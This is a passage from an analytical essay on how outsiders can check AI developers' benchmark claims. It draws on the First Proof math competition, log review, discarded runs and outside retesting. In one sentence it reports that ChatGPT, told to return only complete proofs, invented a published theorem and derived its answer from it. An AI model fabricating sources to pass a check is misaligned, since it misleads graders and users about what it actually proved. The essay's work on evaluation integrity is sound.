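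The AAIMES Network also warns that rigid standards may encourage gaming or hold back better methods. STREAM tries to limit gaming by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For instance, it asks whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key instead of asking how the test was developed. Still, any standard that awards points encourages companies to pursue the ones that are easiest to earn. A rule requiring the raw score beside every processed score would be harder to satisfy with words alone, because the developer would have to publish a number.

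To support stricter disclosure rules, McCaslin and colleagues cite other industries in which companies presented misleading evidence about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show that companies can't always be trusted to report on themselves. But both industries already had compulsory testing overseen by regulators, so compulsory disclosure would not have been enough unless someone could detect false disclosures.

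## Checking that a disclosure is true

A developer can fill in every line of a disclosure form and still leave out a hint it gave the model or a run it discarded. Whether outsiders can detect the omission depends on the evidence they have, and evidence that an answer is right may reveal nothing about how the developer got it.

OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October 2026 shows that results can be much easier to check than the process that produced them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model 4,000 open problems and claims results on 372 of them. That is a rate of 9.3%, or about 5.9% counting only the problems OpenAI considers fully solved. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Anyone with a computer can check those proofs, though somebody still has to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems.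 But OpenAI published its prompts, and short summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten results, and the 9.3% rests on OpenAI's own count of the problems it tried.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | A formal proof or blind expert review | The formal statement may differ from the problem, or the experts may miss an error |
| Nobody helped the model | A complete log of the run | The help may have come before the log begins |
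| The model had one attempt | An outside tester who starts every run | The test may repeat questions the developer has already tried |
| The score is typical | A rerun by somebody else | The model may have changed since |

*From Solvers to Research* makes a related distinction between rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing its argument independently. Reviewers may be able to rebuild a proof and independently reconstruct its argument even if the model found it only once in a thousand attempts.

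### First Proof takes over the testing

In the first round of First Proof, participants ran their own systems and described what they had done. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done alone and how much mathematicians had guided it. For the second batch, the organisers decided to run every test themselves.

First Proof used ten problems that mathematicians contributed from their own unpublished research, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Entrants had to supply code that called publicly available models, took in all ten problems at once and returned answers within 24 hours, with no further interaction. They also had to let First Proof publish the code, outputs and logs.

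*First Proof Second Batch* describes how the organisers tested each system. They started a fresh rented computer on their own account, copied the code and problems onto it, and ran the code. The system could use the internet to call models and fetch papers, but only the operator could connect to the machine from outside. When the run ended, the organisers collected the outputs and logs and shut the machine down. Nobody could give the system hints, ask it for clarification or choose among its answers during the run.

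The organisers rate the autonomy of the AI systems as "near-guaranteed" in this batch, compared with "not verified" in the first. The remaining doubt is mostly about the companies that supply the models, because their servers received the problems and First Proof could see only what came back. In principle, a company could have answered with a different model from the one it named, or had its staff read the questions. There is no sign that any company did either, and it would have had to pick the ten problems out of its ordinary traffic.

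Thirty expert referees graded the answers, which carried random animal names in place of the systems' own. Two or three referees read each answer, and the editors then gave one of four verdicts. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. These are the totals from the published verdicts:

| System | Main base model | Passed | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
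| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and solved the same five problems. ProofCouncil solved two problems that no other system did, including one on random processes where its proof differed from the human one and impressed the referees. But ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6, which both ChatGPT and the UCLA harness solved, because OpenAI's servers kept sending errors until ProofCouncil ran out of time.

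According to a footnote, ChatGPT's own answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry. The footnote doesn't give the reason. If ChatGPT got a second chance after a server error and ProofCouncil didn't, the comparison was slightly unfair to ProofCouncil. The organisers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved the problem too, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven".

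Because every verdict is public, readers who disagree with the grading can also recalculate the totals. The organisers told referees that a correct and comprehensible proof should never rank below minor revisions, however bad its citations. On Problem 2, all three passing answers closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, and two of them didn't cite it. The organisers say a journal would probably have rejected one of these two immediately.

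The selection of problems may have tilted the comparison against Momus. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several models, none of which solved any of the ten that the organisers kept. These models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, on which Momus relied, but not GPT-5.5 Pro, because OpenAI did not offer it with a guarantee that no data would be kept. The effect was probably small, since the organisers dropped only two problems at this stage, both because of existing results in the literature.

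### The third batch

The third batch followed in October 2026, with five systems and proofs of up to 12 pages. The organisers again allowed 24 hours per system and no human input. Their press release (First Proof, 2026) gives the top two scores as nine and seven out of ten. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the referees' scores for all five systems, and *Third Batch* (First Proof, 2026) lists the models behind each one.

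| System | Models it used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and its Pro version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Claude models (Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil solved two more problems than the direct test of Astra and cost $1,888 rather than $36, but these figures don't isolate what the harness contributed. ProofCouncil used five models from three companies, including a Pro version of Astra that the direct test did not use. It also spent 52 times as much, and some of its lead might have come from making more attempts. MerLean also used Astra and solved three fewer problems than the direct test, so adding more software around a model doesn't reliably help.

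The lead could also be luck. Jiang and colleagues list scores showing that ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen 62.5% of the time. To measure the harness's effect, First Proof would need to run ProofCouncil with Astra as its only model, run Astra alone with the same budget and a way to choose among its answers, and repeat both on many more problems.

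The organisers say that ProofCouncil answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch. That implies a previous score of seven, but the verdicts published in June add up to six. The press release probably counts Problem 6 as correct, which would be generous but defensible. The improvement is two or three problems, on a different set of questions. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because First Proof published the verdict on every answer.

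The third batch also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to return nothing when they don't have a proof. The scale for correctness runs from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counts as correct. If a blank is worth 0, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −1, answering raises a system's expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The second batch had no such penalty, and OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof. On Problem 4, ChatGPT invented a published theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and deduced the result from that.

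The counts in the table leave out the penalty, so a blank and a badly wrong proof both add nothing. Siege left some problems unanswered, so it might rank above MerLean by total score, even though MerLean solved one more problem.

Jiang and colleagues also ran their own system, Ansatz, on the same ten problems and report nine successes. They do not claim to have matched ProofCouncil, and the equal scores don't establish that they did. A language model within Ansatz accepted the nine proofs, but no expert has graded them, and the search ran past its time limit on two problems. Both scores may be accurate, but ProofCouncil's has passed a much harder check.

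### The systems that stayed out

First Proof's rules limited which systems it tested. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* reports that the second batch did not include Google's Aletheia or the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and attributes this to the difficulty of ruling out human help. Another reason, according to the organisers, is that they want to inform mathematicians about systems that mathematicians can use.

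That is a sensible aim, but it means the second batch couldn't show the most that AI could do in June 2026. Scientific American reported that the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models in the first round. A controlled test of those internal systems could have shown how much of the gap came from human help, but the second batch excluded them.

Outside testing can include unreleased models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems chosen in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Because a computer checked every solution, nobody had to trust OpenAI or a referee about whether the proofs were right. But the released version may differ from the one tested, and outsiders can't repeat the test on a model they can't use.

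Checking also takes people's time. First Proof needed new problems, a written solution to each, and about 30 experts who met for two days to grade the answers. Running Astra on the ten problems in October cost $36, a tiny fraction of what it took to check its answers.

### Reading the logs

When outsiders can't run a test, the next best evidence is its transcripts. A transcript, or log, records what went into the model and what came out, along with any tools it used. A reviewer can start with simple checks:

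1. Match the logs to the task list, to see whether any task has no run or more than one.
2. Compare the prompts, to see whether some tasks came with extra instructions.
3. Look for messages that neither the model nor the harness wrote.
4. Check what the model looked up, in case it found the answer or the grader's code.
5. Compare the last output with the answer that received the grade.

First Proof's records show how much a reader can find this way. The Momus team reported that at least four of its system's calls showed signs of a timing fault that had corrupted the run, including disclaimers that the harness had inserted into the answers. Momus's single pass is therefore weaker evidence about its base model than it seems.

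The token count for Problem 6, the one with the separate retry, also looks unusual. ChatGPT used between about 60,000 and 150,000 input tokens on each of the other nine problems in the second batch, probably because it was reading papers or search results as it worked, but the figure for Problem 6 rounds to zero. The retry may have run without a search tool, or the software may have failed to record what the model read. Readers can ask the organisers about this, but they wouldn't have known to ask if the organisers had published only the score.

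The four systems in the second batch produced about 118 million output tokens in total, too many for reviewers to read in full. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need nearly 6,000 hours, assuming the companies made all of the models' reasoning readable. Reviewers therefore must search for suspicious patterns, have another model flag passages, or read a sample. Any review should include a random sample, because a search finds only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to look for.

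The choice of reviewer also matters. In one version of Jiang and colleagues' system, agents reviewed their own mathematical claims and rejected 3 of 831. A separate verifier then examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The sample was not random, so the 10% rejection rate can't be applied to all the claims, and the verifier was itself a model that could be wrong. But the second review reduced the number of problems the system had apparently solved from seven to six. A developer that reviews its own transcripts has the same difficulty, and it also has a commercial incentive to overlook problems.

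### Runs that leave no trace

A complete and accurate log can still mislead, because it covers only one run. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 10% of its attempts. A developer makes 20 attempts, which gives an 88% chance of at least one success, then publishes the transcript of a successful attempt and deletes the rest. A reviewer who reads the transcript will find a single prompt, no hints and a correct proof, but no sign of the other 19 attempts.

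Cryptography can verify only part of a disclosure. A developer can publish a hash of each log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This shows that nobody edited the log afterwards, but not that the developer published a hash for every run. Registering each run under a number with an outside body before it starts is better, since the developer then has to account for every number. The developer could still make unregistered practice runs and register only once it knew what worked.

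If another company supplies the model, a reviewer can look for missing runs by comparing the supplier's bill with the logs. The costs of three of the four systems in the second batch come from such bills. If an entrant had paid for 40 million tokens and its logs contained only 10 million, it would need to explain the difference. A developer that tests its own model on its own computers receives no bill, so this check is unavailable in the case where outsiders most need it.

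An outsider can also rerun the test. If a developer claims that its model solves 70% of 200 tasks on the first attempt, and a careful rerun gives 58%, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer may have discarded runs, but a different harness or an updated model could produce the same gap, so a rerun can show that a score is not typical without showing why.

The most reliable protection combines two of First Proof's rules, neither of which would be enough alone. Entrants had no access to the problems before the test, so they couldn't have tuned their systems on them. The organisers started the runs, so they knew how many there were, and a developer couldn't secretly keep the best of several tries.

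### Outside testing of every release

The same approach could extend to the benchmark scores that companies publish when they release a model. Third parties would run every test in the announcement twice, once with a standard set-up used for all models and once with a set-up the company chooses, and the announcement would have to show both scores. Because the company's own set-up would also be tested, it would have less reason to complain that the standard one held its model back.

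ARC Prize already does this for its own benchmark, and its two runs of GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning effort cost $43,430 together. Twelve tests at that price would cost about $520,000 per model, but most tests should be cheaper. If each model in *FrontierMath Erdős* had $300 for every problem, the spending limit was $20,400 per model. Large developers could easily afford either sum, but a university that releases a small model might not be able to, so a fixed requirement could favour the biggest companies unless somebody else paid.

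The tester's source of funding also matters. First Proof has accepted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests. The donations are unrestricted, the foundation publishes its expenses, and its editors and directors receive none of the money. Those are good precautions for a project with a few donors. A commercial tester that relied on developers choosing it for its income would face more pressure, so a common fund that assigned testers to models would be safer than letting each company hire its own.

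Access is harder to arrange. Companies want scores on the day of release, so testers would need the model in advance. First Proof took about two weeks from the start of testing to publication in both of its later batches, mostly because people had to grade the proofs. Tests with automatic graders would be quicker. If a company won't provide early access, it could publish its own scores, clearly labeled, and replace them when the outside results arrive, though most of the news coverage would be over by then.

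Testers who send requests to a name such as "GPT-6 Astra" and receive text also can't be sure that the public will get the same model under that name. To check, an evaluator can repeat a random sample of the tasks through an ordinary customer account after the release and look for a drop in scores larger than chance would explain. An open-weight model avoids most of the problem because anyone can download the same files. In First Proof's third batch, the only open-weight model was Kimi K3, the weakest entrant.

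The company's own set-up also needs checking, since it could contain code written for a particular test. First Proof required entrants to publish their code. Anthropic accepted this for its set-up, Siege, so the rule evidently doesn't deter every company. But First Proof did not also run Claude Opus 5.5 with a plain prompt, so its results don't show whether Siege helped or hindered the model. Running every model with both set-ups would have shown this.

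### How much to publish

First Proof can publish nearly everything because each batch uses new problems. Anyone who repeats the June test now has to allow for the possibility that the model has seen the published solutions, in training or through a web search. A benchmark that has to last for years must keep its questions private, so it can't publish full logs, which would reveal most of them.

For tests of dangerous skills, full logs could also help an attacker. Reporting tiers, which give different readers different amounts of detail, are a way to keep such results checkable. A simple version might look like this:

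| Reader | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Scores, rules, and counts of attempts, retries, exclusions and human acts | Whether the numbers add up and which scores are comparable |
| Approved researchers | Logs with dangerous details removed | Whether the runs followed the stated rules |
| An auditor or government body | Full logs, the questions, and access to the developer's records | Whether any runs are missing |

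Most of the steps that change a score belong in the first row, since publishing counts reveals nothing about the questions. For the lower rows, the public has to trust someone else's reading. An auditor that says it "reviewed the evaluation" could have read every transcript or only attended a presentation. It can make its statement much more useful by publishing how many runs it found in the developer's records, how many of those the developer had reported, and how many transcripts it read, none of which reveals anything dangerous.
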